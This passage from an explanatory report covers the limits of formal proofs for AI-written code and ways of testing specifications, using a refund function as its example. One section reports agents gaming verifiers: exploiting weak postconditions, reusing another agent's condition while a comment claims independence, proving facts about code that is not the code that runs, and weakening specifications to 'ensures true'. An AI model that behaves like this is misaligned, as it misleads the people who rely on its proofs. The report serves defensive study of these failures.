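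The proof may also apply only to a simplified version of the real program. Dafny's `int` is a whole number of any size, so a proof about it doesn't cover rounding errors if the shop stores prices as decimal fractions. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their translation from Rust to Lean by running 19,555 cases in both languages, and found no differences in the results. They still had to rewrite parts of 27 problems before they could be translated. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) lists operating-system calls and hardware faults as further gaps, and proposes keeping all code that touches them in a small layer for people to inspect.

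A proof can also contain hidden assumptions. Lean lets a user leave part of a proof unfinished with the word `sorry`, or add a new axiom, which is a statement accepted without proof. Dafny has a similar command, `assume`. These are useful while the work is in progress, but a single false assumption can make any statement provable. A checker should therefore list the assumptions each proof depends on. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 when proofs with disallowed axioms were excluded.

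A result that relies on an extra axiom can still be true. *Vero*'s grader rejected 368 results for using extra axioms, and most of them used a Lean command that checks a statement by running compiled code instead of using the kernel. One such statement, about a text-encoding alphabet, was true, but accepting it would have meant trusting Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel.

The checker can also be faulty. Amrollahi and colleagues describe such faults in Lean's kernel as rare. The software around a verified program is a more likely source of errors. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, mostly at the interfaces between verified and unverified code.

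### How models exploit specifications

A model trained to satisfy a verifier can learn to look for weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 618 programming tasks in Dafny. A program earned the full reward if it passed the verifier and left the specification unchanged, and a tenth of that if it only compiled. The average reward on new tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58, which looked like a large improvement.

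The logged answers to five tasks showed that part of this improvement came from weaknesses in the specifications. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so the model could return 0, as the `refund` function always does. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the area of a farm, and the model called the helper instead of computing the area itself. Neither answer broke any rule. The researcher then used an AI model to screen a larger set of 2,334 tasks for faithful specifications, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149.

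*When Verification Is Not Agreement*, a 2026 study, reports a similar case. One agent turned the entry rules of clinical trials into a formal condition, and another wrote a program from its own reading of the same rules. If the verifier proved that the two matched, the rules were probably clear. In one trial, the second agent's program called the first agent's condition, so the proof succeeded automatically. A comment in the code still described an "independent reading". The researchers' structural check found only this case, and removing it lowered the rate of agreement in that group from 14.3 to 13.2 per cent.

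Agents can also submit proofs that do not apply to the program that runs. While developing *Vero*, Ye and colleagues found a submission in which the proofs were about one definition of a function and the compiled program ran another. The compiled version was a correct route-finding algorithm and matched the reference on 20,440 generated examples, so comparing outputs would not have revealed the mismatch.

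An agent with write access to the specification can make the proof easier by weakening the postcondition, for instance to `ensures true`, or by adding a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. Bursuc and colleagues blocked such changes and checked for other known ways around the verifier. Most experiments take similar precautions, so they do not show how often agents would rewrite a specification if they could. Locking the file does not help when the agent's job is to write the specification. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models for that job, gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`, because an empty specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

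Accidents can have the same effect. In the *SpecAgent* (2026) experiments, an older tool had to copy out each program while adding specifications. It changed the code of two real systems, so its proofs no longer applied to the originals. The shop should compare both the code and the specification with the approved versions before accepting a proof.

### Testing the specification

Faulty specifications are common even when experts write them. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on the CLEVER benchmark and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In another 13 entries, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had poor translations from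 another language.

AI models are also worse at writing specifications than at writing programs. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 92 per cent of problems but a correct specification for only 48 per cent. Agents can now prove all the benchmark's theorems, so writing the specification is the weakest step.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, test specifications by turning them into programs that can run on examples. They use four kinds, shown here for `refund`:

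| Example | What a good specification does |
|---|---|
| A valid input: (100, 0, 40) | Allows it |
| An invalid input: (100, −5, 40) | Excludes it |
| A valid input with the right result: (100, 0, 40) gives 40 | Accepts the result |
| A valid input with a wrong result: (100, 0, 40) gives 0 | Rejects the result |

The limits-only specification fails the last check. A contradictory precondition fails the first check. The precondition that leaves out price corrections also fails the first check if the team includes (50, 60, 10) among the valid inputs. Someone who knows the shop's refund policy can supply such examples even if they can't read Dafny.

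The researchers applied this method to 581 programming problems, taking their examples from official tests and from inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every check for 78 per cent of the problems, and the other leading models managed 51 to 58 per cent. An AI judge that read the specifications missed 26 per cent of the faults the examples revealed. Running a specification on examples is evidently more reliable than asking another model to read it, though passing them all does not prove that the specification is right.

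A team can also test a specification by planting faults, as in mutation testing. One way is to change the program and see whether the verifier still accepts it. Small changes are not enough. With the limits-only specification, the verifier rejects all four non-equivalent mutants used earlier to measure the tests of `refund`, including the one without the guard, but it would still accept a function that always returns 0. Replacing the whole function body with `return 0` exposes this weakness.

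*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* proposes the other way, which is to plant faults in the specification. Suppose a tool changes `result == request` to `result <= request` in the full specification. A function that pays nothing on ordinary requests would then satisfy it. The team will catch the change if its examples include 0 as a wrong result for (100, 0, 40). If they don't, the team knows which example to add.

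Proof tools can find some faults in specifications without human review. *Vero* lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Submitting such a proof also gives an agent facing an impossible task a useful alternative to gaming the metric. This method cannot detect a specification that is merely too weak, because many programs can meet it.

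### Where proofs are worth their cost

For `refund`, the full specification is longer than the one-line function, so a developer saves no time by reading it instead of the code. Proofs save reading time when the specification is much shorter than the program. A fast sorting program may be long, but its specification needs only two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. The specification for a compression program is similarly short, requiring only that unpacking a packed file returns the original. In *Vero*, the average repository came from about 2,900 lines of source code and had 63 specifications. Those specifications are still a lot to read, and the reader must also understand the definitions they use.

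Most of the human effort now goes into writing and checking the specification. Ye and colleagues spent several hours to a few days on each repository. But one specification can serve many versions of the code. If the shop spends $100 of a developer's time specifying a function and agents then revise the function 50 times, the specification costs $2 per revision. A new proof at the average VeriContest price adds $1.35. The saving disappears if the shop changes its refund policy every month, because each change requires a new specification and another careful review.

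Formal proof obligations best suit programs whose requirements are stable and precise and whose faults do serious damage, such as cryptography, file-format readers, operating-system kernels, account ledgers and blockchain contracts. Serbanuta and colleagues have used their verifier on blockchain software since June 2026, but they do not yet know how well their benchmark results carry over to code whose specifications they must write from scratch.

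In the shop, the rule that nobody receives more than they paid is worth specifying and proving for all the code that moves money. Proofs are not worthwhile for the wording of the refund page, the layout of the form or experiments with new features, because their requirements are vague or change too often. Changes to these parts still need tests and human review, and the developers will have more time for both if they no longer have to read every change to the payment code.
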